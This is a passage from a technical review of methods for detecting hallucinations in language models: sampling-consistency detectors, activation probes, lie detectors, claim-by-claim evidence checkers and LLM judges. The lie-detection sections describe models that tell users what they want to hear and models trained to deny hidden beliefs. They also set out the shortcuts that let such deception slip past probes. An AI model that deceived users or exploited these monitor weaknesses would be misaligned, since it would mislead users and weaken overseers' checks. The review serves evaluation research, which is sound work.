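| Difference in the words of full responses | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Difference in the meaning of full responses | 0.08 to 0.26 |

Even these detectors use the same three responses that determined the groups. For LLaDA, Darshan and colleagues also collected 18 responses to each of 150 questions, and used half to group the errors and the other half to score them. The gap remained clear on TriviaQA and was smaller on HotpotQA. On PopQA it almost disappeared, at 0.07 when the detector compared words and 0.02 when it compared meaning. Repeated errors are harder to detect, but a detector that followed how the diffusion models filled in a single answer, without comparing answers, still reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.79 on them.

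The circularity matters less to an operator than to researchers. Researchers still don't fully know whether repeated errors are harder to detect in general. But a detector that measures agreement will certainly miss errors on which the answers agree, so an operator who installs one needs to know how common those errors are.

In the study, the share of errors that were repeated depended on the model. It was between 59% and 77% for LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, but only 16% to 30% for Dream. The share also depended on what counted as the same answer. When the researchers counted two answers as the same only if each implied the other, as semantic entropy does, the overall range dropped from 16–77% to 7–56%. The figures also rest on only three samples, and with 18 samples, about a fifth of LLaDA's errors changed groups.

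The mixture of errors can change a detector's published score even if the detector itself works no differently. If $g$ is the share of errors that repeat, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = g \cdot \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{repeated}} + (1-g)\cdot \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{varying}}$$

On TriviaQA, the detector's AUC for repeated errors was 0.51 with both LLaDA and Dream. But 77% of LLaDA's errors were repeated, compared with 30% of Dream's, so the overall AUC comes to 0.61 for LLaDA and 0.77 for Dream. Someone who saw only the overall AUCs might conclude that the detector works better on Dream.

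The same question can also produce a repeated error in one model and a varying error in another. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 of their shared questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated a wrong answer while Dream varied, and on 17 the reverse happened. For example, when asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, which was *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. This is only one pair of models, both of an unusual type, but it suggests that any list of questions that are safe to leave to an uncertainty detector would change with the model.

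### Larger and better-trained models

All four of those models are small by current standards, but larger models repeat errors too. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared small and large models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, up to about 70 billion parameters. It used a stricter definition, counting an error as repeated only if all 15 samples meant the same as the model's main answer. Varying errors became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly. If this continues, the errors that remain in better models will increasingly be those that the detectors miss. The trend may not hold for today's much stronger models, but the result gives no reason to expect the problem to go away by itself.

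Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy and word probabilities on four models. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82–0.92 on varying errors and 0.36–0.54 on repeated ones, but this comparison is circular in the same way as the raw gap above. Word probabilities, which don't compare samples, showed a similar drop, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63. This is plausible because an answer the model keeps repeating must have a large share of its probability. The two kinds of score therefore measure much the same thing, even if an operator runs both.

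Training may make models give the same answer more often. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers had the same meaning. With answers grouped this way, semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, whether the answers are right or wrong, so its AUC on them is 0.5. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability at each token of a single answer did slightly better, at 0.60. Making the sampling more random hardly helped.

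Liu traced this to preference tuning, the stage in which developers train a model towards answers that people prefer. The untuned version of Qwen3-14B gave answers that all had the same meaning on 1% of questions, and the tuned version did so on 28.5%. The effect was much weaker in other models, at 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, which had a different training recipe. The 40% figure also depends on how one compares answers, and comparing them by meaning vectors raised it to 79%. A test of common misconceptions is also about the worst case for an uncertainty detector. But the difference between the two versions of Qwen is hard to dismiss, and it weakens the assumption because it shows that a model can repeat an answer due to how its developers tuned it, whether or not it has seen good evidence for that answer.

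### Consistency and correctness

So far, "repeated" has meant that the model gives the same answer to an identical prompt. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, February 2026) varied the prompt instead. It tested 16 older models on multiple-choice questions, each in 10 to 50 versions that differed only in the order of the options, the order of the worked examples or the phrasing. The paper calls the resulting changes in individual answers prompt multiplicity. A model's overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when many of its answers change. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the accuracy of Llama2-13B-Chat stayed within about half a percentage point of 35%, but its answers to about 60% of the questions changed between versions.

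Ganesh and colleagues counted an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt would produce it at least 80% of the time. They tested four detectors on three question sets to see whether scores differed more between right and wrong answers or between consistent and inconsistent ones. Scores differed significantly (at the 5% level) between consistent and inconsistent answers in eleven of twelve comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in six of twelve. On TruthfulQA, none of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones.

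One error on TruthfulQA shows why. When asked who was the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but Parks's story is far better known, and Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the model probably picked up the popular version. Repeating the question would not reveal the mistake, because the model would keep giving the same answer.

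The statistics do not fully support the paper's claim that such methods "detect consistency, not correctness". A significance test on 16 averages shows that the models tended to differ in the same direction, but not by how much. Averaging also discards most of the information that a detector would use on individual answers, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. In addition, the detector called SelfCheck asks the model whether its chosen answer is correct, without resampling anything. But the direction of the result agrees with what Darshan and Tan found by other means, and six successes out of twelve suggest that consistency carries some information about truth. Consistency is least informative where people share the model's mistakes.

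Rewording a prompt may reveal some errors that repeating it does not. When Ganesh and colleagues let models retrieve passages from Wikipedia, accuracy improved, but many previously consistent errors became inconsistent because different phrasings of a question retrieved different passages. An operator whose assistant searches for documents could therefore reword the question and rerun the search for each sample. If every sample uses the same retrieved page, a mistake on that page will probably appear in every answer.

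### Which false claims will pass

An uncertainty detector should do best with facts on which the model has no fixed answer, such as an obscure birthday, a made-up reference or the composer of a little-known piece. It will probably miss popular misconceptions, facts that have changed since the developers collected the training data, and wrong associations that the model has learned firmly, such as Noto and baseball. It will probably also miss most of the 60 false answers that the invented assistant copies each day from an outdated help page, and any reasoning mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

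The number of errors the detector misses depends mainly on the share that repeat. Suppose it catches 80% of varying errors at a threshold that flags 10% of sound answers. If repeated errors get the same scores as sound answers, it will flag only 10% of them. The table shows how many of the 500 false answers a day it would miss at the lowest and highest shares of repeated errors that Darshan and colleagues measured under either way of grouping, and at a value in between.

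| Share of errors that repeat | Repeated errors missed | Varying errors missed | All misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7% | 32 | 93 | 125 |
| 40% | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| 77% | 347 | 23 | 370 |

At 40%, the model would repeat 180 of the 240 false answers that reach customers. More samples would catch some of the other 60 but almost none of the 180. The operator can estimate what share of the assistant's false answers are repeated by taking a few hundred answers that labellers have found false, asking each question ten more times, and counting how often the same false answer returns. A new version of the model would require a new count.

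## Detectors that read the model's activations

Comparing a model's answers can't expose a mistake that it makes every time. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations from a single answer to estimate how likely that answer is to be wrong. It adds almost no computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. But unlike an uncertainty detector, a probe needs labelled examples, and what it detects depends on the labels and on anything else in the examples that correlates with them.

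### Building a probe

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag made-up names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They followed the usual steps:

1. Collect answers. They had five open models write long, detailed texts about scientific topics, famous people, publications and court cases.
2. Label them. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out each entity, searched the web for it, and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.
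3. Record activations. Each layer of a model produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. They kept the list from a layer about 95% of the way through the model.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the activations and labels.
5. Choose a threshold above which to flag an entity.

The classifier is logistic regression:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

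Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations at token $i$, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights, one per activation, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If there were only two activations, 0.5 and 0.2, with weights 2 and −1 and $b = -0.3$, the sum would be 0.5 and the probability 0.62. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until tokens labelled as hallucinated score high and the others score low. An entity gets the score of its highest-scoring token because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002".

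Training sets the formula's weights to separate the two groups of examples as well as possible, whether or not their labels are correct, so a probe also learns the labeller's mistakes. A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling process caught 81% of the errors but also marked 16% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. The labeller's web searches can also turn up unreliable sources such as KPMG's report.

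The probes still did much better than semantic entropy. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is for probes with adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. Adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long factual texts | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
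| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The mathematics result is surprising, because the training examples contained only labelled entities and no mathematics.

At a threshold that flagged 10% of the sound entities in long factual texts, the linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated ones and the probe with adapters caught 72%. These rates are per entity, so if an answer contains ten sound entities and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. An operator who withholds any answer with a flagged entity would need a much higher threshold, which would miss more errors. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token scored too high. They found that any meaningful reduction in wrong answers also eliminated about half of the right ones, and they do not consider the probes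 ready for production.

The probes also worked on text by other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of the five models, then had that model read what the others had written. AUCs were usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. Probes on larger models did better, and larger models' errors were harder for every probe to detect. This suggests that the probes mostly detect claims a well-informed reader would doubt, and rely little on any signal specific to the model that wrote the text. If so, a probe will probably miss mistakes that the model reading the text would also make.

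### Errors and lies

Researchers also train probes to detect lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition, that a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. Researchers usually take a model's "belief" to be the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. Suppose the invented assistant tells a customer that the return period is 30 days because an outdated help page gives that figure. This false claim isn't a lie, so a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag it. If the assistant would normally answer 14 days but agrees to 30 because the customer insists, it is lying by this definition.

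Probes have trouble catching falsehoods that a model represents as true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two models complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might wrongly write "Chicago" because the training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. For an obscure person, it might write a city with no connection to the name. To tell these cases apart, the researchers blocked the model's access to the name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

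For Llama-3-8B, the best probe had an AUC of 0.93 on unassociated errors but 0.69 on associated ones. The answer's probability, which needs no probe, scored 0.86 and 0.49. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or false. The sorting rule contributes to this result because it selects errors that depend on the name about as much as correct answers do. However, the probes still did poorly on associated errors after training on 1,000 labelled examples of them, even though they could use any other difference between those errors and correct answers.

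Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on roughly the third of subjects with the most-visited Wikipedia pages. A probe may therefore perform worse than its overall AUC on an assistant that mostly gets questions about well-known things.

A lie might be easier to detect, because the model's activations could reflect both the answer it would normally give and the one it writes. But a probe that separates true statements from false ones doesn't necessarily detect lies. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind and also worked well on the other four. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. They asked Llama-3.3-70B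 a science question, then asked it again after a fictional user with relevant expertise had stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The probes scored about 0.55 on these lies, close to guessing.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data, including the lies, did well on all of them, so the activations contained a usable signal that probes trained only on the factual examples had not learned to find. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may still escape a broadly trained probe. Some of the supposed lies may also have been sincere, because a model may change its mind when an expert disagrees with it.

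### What lie detectors learn from their labels

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on role-play in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026). Three models answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted a character's false answer as a lie if the ordinary assistant consistently answered correctly. Most of the probes had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But all the false answers and none of the true ones followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognising the instruction.

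The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the character's instruction. They also built a test in which the wrong answer obeys an instruction and the right one doesn't. For example, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUCs for four of the earlier probes and a new one by von Klinski and colleagues.

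| Examples that the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Wrong answer obeys |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "did you lie?" after honest and dishonest answers | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
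| True and false statements, some after an order to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The second probe's training data contains no false statements. Its labels record only which instruction came first, so it is not surprising that the probe fails when the instructions are the same. In the last column, all four earlier probes score far below 0.5, which means they rate the wrong but obedient answer as more honest. Models normally give true answers when they follow instructions, so most training data can't be used to train a probe to distinguish honesty from obedience.

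The new probe's perfect score in the last column means little, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its result on the characters is better evidence, because its training data included no characters. Other shortcuts surely remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character's instruction.

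Probes also do worse on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as an assumption that the user is female. The models mentioned the hidden belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their replies. On ordinary models prompted to lie, the "did you lie?" probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81, and an older probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had 0.85. On the models trained to lie, these fell to 0.65 and 0.52. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

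Part of the fall came from the thresholds. The older probe's AUC was still 0.75 on the trained liars, so it still usually ranked lies above honest replies. But the researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, and that threshold no longer separated lies from honest replies well. Mistakes in setting a threshold can also distort published results. An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the study's released code set the threshold, and the probe then caught 73%.

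### Shortcuts in hallucination data

Probes for ordinary errors can also learn shortcuts. *RAGTruth* (2024), the collection of answers with hand-marked hallucinations, covers answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers contained a hallucination, compared with 52% and 46% for the other two tasks. Their rule, which flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else, had an AUC of 0.71, while three published detectors that read the model's internals scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

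A detector could easily learn this rule. The data-to-text prompts use a distinctive format, JSON, and a simple probe identified them from the activations with a perfect AUC. The published detector ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.73 across all three tasks but only 0.40 to 0.64 within each task. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on another set of questions, SQuAD, the overall AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. They recommend comparing every detector with a naive rule and testing it on a dataset not used to train it.

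Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to design labels that keep a probe from relying on shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the word fits. A correct answer followed by "True" and a wrong answer followed by "False" are both positive examples, and the other two combinations are negative. Correct and wrong answers appear equally often in both groups, so a tendency for wrong answers to be longer, for example, would not help the probe.

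The probes were trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on two others, in three small models. The new probes beat ordinary probes in five of the six tests, but their AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, and even 0.74 is too low for a detector used alone. On the original trivia questions, the ordinary probes did better for two of the three models, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts that work only there. The comparison is confounded because the two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens.

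Bhandari and colleagues also found that small neural networks beat linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 on the original questions. This seems to conflict with *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026), which found that nearly all of the signal in its paired examples lay along one direction, the difference between the two groups' average activations. Plain logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.95, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance.

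The labels may explain part of the disagreement. Whether an added word such as "True" fits depends on both the word and whether the answer is correct, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the right label in all four cases. A neural network probe can combine the two facts itself, but a linear probe can succeed only if the model has already computed whether the word fits. The larger probes' advantage may therefore come more from this particular task than from how models represent truth.

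The most encouraging results on RAGTruth come from *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, October 2026). Its probes read the activations of a second model, which is given the documents, the question and the finished answer but generates no text. The probes' AUCs were 0.88 to 0.89, depending on the second model. Asking the same models whether the answer was supported gave AUCs of 0.42 to 0.73, although the researchers tried only one prompt. Differences between tasks contributed little to the probes' scores this time, since the best probe still averaged 0.86 within individual tasks. Without further training, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on questions from HaluEval, another dataset, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries.

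An operator can use this probe with a model whose activations are inaccessible. However, although the probe reads activations, it checks whether the supplied documents support the answer. Like other evidence checkers for faithfulness, it therefore misses errors that come from outdated help pages.

Rathmayr and colleagues also found that training on 15,090 examples that included the documents and had the right kind of label produced a better probe than training on a mismatched set many times larger. Labels from the operator's own system are therefore valuable, but collecting them takes a lot of work. If 5% of answers are false, labellers would have to check about 20,000 randomly chosen answers to find 1,000 false ones. The operator would also need to set the threshold on its own data. The default threshold worked well on the full RAGTruth test, in which 35% of answers contained hallucinations,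 but poorly for two models with rates near 10%.

### Scores that need no trained classifier

Some detectors calculate a fixed score from a model's internals. Two such scores, hidden score and matrix entropy, measure in different ways how spread out the activations of a response are. A third, attention score, measures how much each token attends to itself. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, had Llama-3.1-8B read responses with deliberate faults. The questions concerned multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. These are the AUCs for the most severe version of each fault, across all three subjects:

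| Score | Wrong number | Irrelevant | Incoherent | Cut short |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden score | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

All three are close to guessing on plain factual errors, even though the researchers reported the best layer for each result. A test set full of rambling or irrelevant answers could make any of them look like a good hallucination detector. On multiplication alone, the hidden score reached an AUC of 0.92 for wrong numbers, but typical scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer's score with the scores of nearby numbers, such as the answer plus or minus 1, 2 or 5. This raised the hidden score's AUC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96. For a sentence about a returns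 policy, it is much less clear which alternatives would count as "nearby".

Another method aims directly at errors that the model repeats. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, start from the idea that a model learns a well-supported fact from many contexts, so small disturbances hardly affect it, while a memorised mistake is more fragile. Their method finds the main name in an answer and computes a gradient, which describes how the weights in the model's last block would have to change to make that name more probable. It then adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again. The score is:

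$$S = \lVert g \rVert \,\bigl(1 - \cos(g, g')\bigr)$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients before and after the noise, and $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of $g$. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. If the length is 2, the score is 0.2 for a cosine of 0.9 and 1.6 for a cosine of 0.2.

Liew and colleagues tested the method on repeated errors by sampling five answers to each question and keeping only questions on which the answers largely agreed. On two older Llama models and three question sets, the method had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy did better than guessing, so some disagreement probably remained among the answers. The gradient shrinks as the model's probability for its answer approaches 1, so the score partly repeats what word probabilities measure, but it still did better on these questions than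 length-normalised entropy, which had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.66.

The method requires access to the model's weights and extra computation for every answer. Liew and colleagues expect it to raise false alarms on rare facts, because a model may have memorised these from a few mentions too. They consider this caution desirable in high-stakes uses, but a company whose customers ask about obscure products may not. The theory covers only what a model has memorised. When the invented assistant copies an outdated return period from a help page, it has read the page correctly, so there is no reason to expect its activations to differ from those behind a true answer. A detector needs a more recent document to catch that error.

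## Detectors that check claims against documents

Evidence checkers compare the text of an answer with documents, regardless of how the model produced it. They can therefore catch a mistake that the model makes every time, and they work on text from any model. Current models still need checking when they summarise a document they have just been given. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites Vectara's summarisation leaderboard as it stood in late October 2026, when the latest models of four developers (Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

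Researchers first built many of these checkers to grade models. FActScore (2023) splits a long answer, such as a biography, into short statements that each make one claim. A language model checks each statement against passages from a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the share of statements that the source supports. Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) replaced the fixed source with Google searches and rewrote each statement to make sense on its own.

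### One answer, step by step

HallDetect is a recent system of this kind, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, illustrate it with an eight-sentence news article about a city's transit plan. A model's summary of the article makes three claims: the council approved $4.2 million to extend a light-rail line, Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion, and the new stations will have underground parking. According to the article, the first is right, the mayor spoke in favour of the plan, and nobody mentioned parking. HallDetect processes the summary in four steps:

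1. Split the answer. A language model copies out each claim word for word. Its prompt forbids corrections, because a model that changed "opposed" to "supported" would hide the error.
2. Find evidence. The program cuts the article into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, as far as its length allows, so that it can compare each claim with single sentences as well as with the whole article.
3. Judge each claim. A much smaller model reads the claim beside each piece and gives probabilities for three verdicts: the piece supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers call this task textual entailment.
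4. Combine the results into one score for the answer.

In the third step, the score of a claim $c$ is its strongest support from any piece $k$ minus its strongest contradiction from any piece:

$$\mathrm{Score}(c) = \max_k P(\text{supports} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradicts} \mid k, c)$$

Oukelmoun and colleagues give these probabilities as an illustration:

| Claim | Strongest support | Strongest contradiction | Score |
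|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The council approved $4.2 million for light rail | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

HallDetect flags an answer if any claim scores zero or less, so it flags this one. It also shows which sentence contradicts the claim about the mayor, so a reviewer doesn't have to reread the article.

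Checking claims separately finds more errors, but it also causes more false alarms. On a set of news summaries, the same small model caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries when it compared each whole summary with the whole article, and 83% of its flags were correct. HallDetect caught 96% to 100%, depending on which model split the summaries into claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. On summaries of dialogue, about four in five of its flags were false alarms. HallDetect both splits the summary and cuts up the article, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Oukelmoun and colleagues have not yet compared HallDetect with MiniCheck, the most similar existing checker.

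### Splitting an answer

Splitting a sentence into parts before checking it can remove the false claim. *FACTOID* (Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence in which President Barack Obama announces that no American troops will go to Ukraine. Joe Biden made that announcement. The sentence is split into a speaker, an act of declaring, and a statement that the US will not send troops. The statement agrees with a White House transcript of Biden's remarks, but the false claim that Obama made it is in none of the three parts. Rawte and colleagues therefore keep the sentence whole and train a model to mark the words that conflict with the evidence.

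That split is unusually crude, and a better one would keep Obama and the announcement together in one claim. HallDetect helps with this by copying claims word for word, but a claim copied from "She opposed it" doesn't identify the person or the plan. Oukelmoun and colleagues call such references the main bottleneck in their system, because they lead to false contradictions. SAFE rewrites claims to supply the missing names, but a model that rewrites a claim can also change its meaning.

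HallDetect also extracts at most ten claims from an answer, so it may never check the twelfth claim of a longer answer, even if that claim contains the only error.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

HallDetect is given the source, but a checker that compares claims with the world has to find its evidence first, usually by searching for passages that share words with the claim, have a similar meaning, or both. It may need more than one search. For example, to confirm that a company's founder was born in France, a checker may need one page that names the founder, another that gives the founder's birthplace, and a third that places that town in France.

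In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated failures to find evidence from failures to use it. They ran 293 claims from three fact-checking test sets through a checker built on a nine-billion-parameter model. When the checker searched small collections containing only evidence that human annotators had selected, one search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. When it had to search the full collections, including nearly 21 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy dropped by 17 to 29 percentage points. The drop on one of the test sets, AVeriTeC, is harder to interpret because the form of the evidence also changed, from annotators' answers to web page text.

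The checker made mistakes even when it had all the evidence. In the small collections, it labeled 34 claims "not enough information" that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and it had all the evidence for 33 of them. The judging model did not reach a verdict on 15 of those 33. It reached a verdict on the other 18, but the program's safety rules overrode it.

One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them. The model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but its verdict was "supported". A rule requires a supporting passage for every "supported" verdict. There was none, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information". On AVeriTeC, these rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%. A program that always answered "refuted" would have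 scored 66%. Pavlíček and colleagues had used all these claims while developing the system, and they treat the findings as exploratory.

A larger model can reach a verdict less often than a smaller one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), models with 9 and 27 billion parameters judged the same 300 claims on the same evidence. The larger model answered "not enough information" 151 times, compared with 93 for the smaller, and recognised 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72. When it did reach a verdict, it was right slightly more often (81%, compared with 75%).

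Sometimes the search finds nothing because nobody has written about the subject. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory. As the articles moved from the starting topic to more obscure ones, the share of claims that the evidence confirmed fell from 94% to 56%. The share it refuted stayed under 2%, so more than 40% of claims about the most obscure topics were neither confirmed nor refuted. The paper concludes that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects. That seems too strong, because some of the unverified claims may also be false.

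An operator therefore needs a rule for undecided claims. Passing them will let invented details about obscure products reach customers, but withholding them will also block many correct answers on the same subjects.

### One score for the whole answer

FActScore is an average over claims, so an answer with ten claims, one of them false, scores 90%. That may be a fair grade for a model's biographies, but it does not make medical instructions safe to send to a patient, because the one false claim could be a wrong dose.

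HallDetect's rule that any claim at or below zero flags the answer is meant to prevent this. For answers in which all $n$ claims score above zero, it uses a geometric mean, which low values pull down more than they would an ordinary average:

$$\text{answer score} = 1 - \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Score}(c_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

The system flags the answer if the answer score is 0.5 or more. If one claim is an invented detail that the source doesn't mention, its support and contradiction will both be low, perhaps 0.10 and 0.05, for a claim score of 0.05. If the answer makes two other claims that score 0.9 each, the answer score is 0.66 and the system flags it. If it makes nine other claims at 0.9, the answer score is 0.33 and it passes. If the two low probabilities were swapped, the invented claim would score −0.05 and the system would flag either answer. So HallDetect reliably flags clear contradictions,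 but whether it flags an invention in a long answer can depend on small differences between two low numbers. An operator could avoid this by requiring every claim to reach a minimum level of support.

### When the source is wrong

HallDetect checks only faithfulness to the supplied document. Suppose a customer asks the invented assistant about returning a laptop. The assistant finds a help page and answers that the customer has 30 days and will get a full refund. Last week the company cut the period to 14 days in its terms of sale, but nobody updated the help page. With invented probabilities, the same method gives these scores:

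| Claim | Against the help page | Against the current terms |
|---|---:|---:|
| The customer has 30 days | 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 | 0.03 − 0.94 = −0.91 |
| The customer will get a full refund | 0.92 − 0.03 = 0.89 | 0.93 − 0.02 = 0.91 |

The first check passes the answer and the second flags it, although the only difference between them is the document.

The second check's result also depends on keeping the two documents separate. If the operator put the help page and the terms in one collection, the claim about 30 days would have support of 0.95 from one and contradiction of 0.94 from the other, for a score of 0.01. The formula does not account for which document is newer or has more authority. A web search has the same problem because it may return old copies of the help page from shopping sites, much as a search about UBS could return KPMG's report. The operator has to decide beforehand which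 source takes precedence, for example that the terms of sale override all others.

### Language models as judges

An operator can also have a language model, called an LLM judge, do the whole check. The judge may use the source document, a web search, or only what it learned in training, and published results often combine these cases.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges in October on 9,852 items covering five types of error. One judge, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, is a general language model, and the other five are decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each without writing text. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

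| Type of error | gpt-6-sol | Best decision model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contradicts known facts | 82% | 79% |
| Invents or overstates facts | 82% | 83% |
| Conflicts with the supplied source, or lacks its support | 83% | 83% |
| Contradicts itself | 77% | 73% |
| Breaks the user's instructions | 79% | 71% |

The judges had a source document only for the third type. On that type, three of them scored within 0.2 points of each other but made very different mistakes. The next table applies their error rates and costs to the invented assistant's 500 false and 9,500 sound answers, assuming the false answers resemble the errors in the test.

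| Judge | False answers missed | Sound answers flagged | Cost per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| pplx (decision model) | 158 (31.5%) | 304 (3.2%) | $0.34 |
| jev (decision model) | 103 (20.6%) | 1,368 (14.4%) | $0.83 |
| gpt-6-sol | 30 (5.9%) | 2,736 (28.8%) | $41 |

Someone who compared only balanced accuracy would choose pplx because it is the cheapest. It would let through five times as many false answers as gpt-6-sol, but gpt-6-sol would withhold more than a quarter of the sound answers. The judges' stated confidence is a limited guide to which verdicts to doubt. Across all five types, gpt-6-sol's stated confidence was at least 90% for 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its mistakes.

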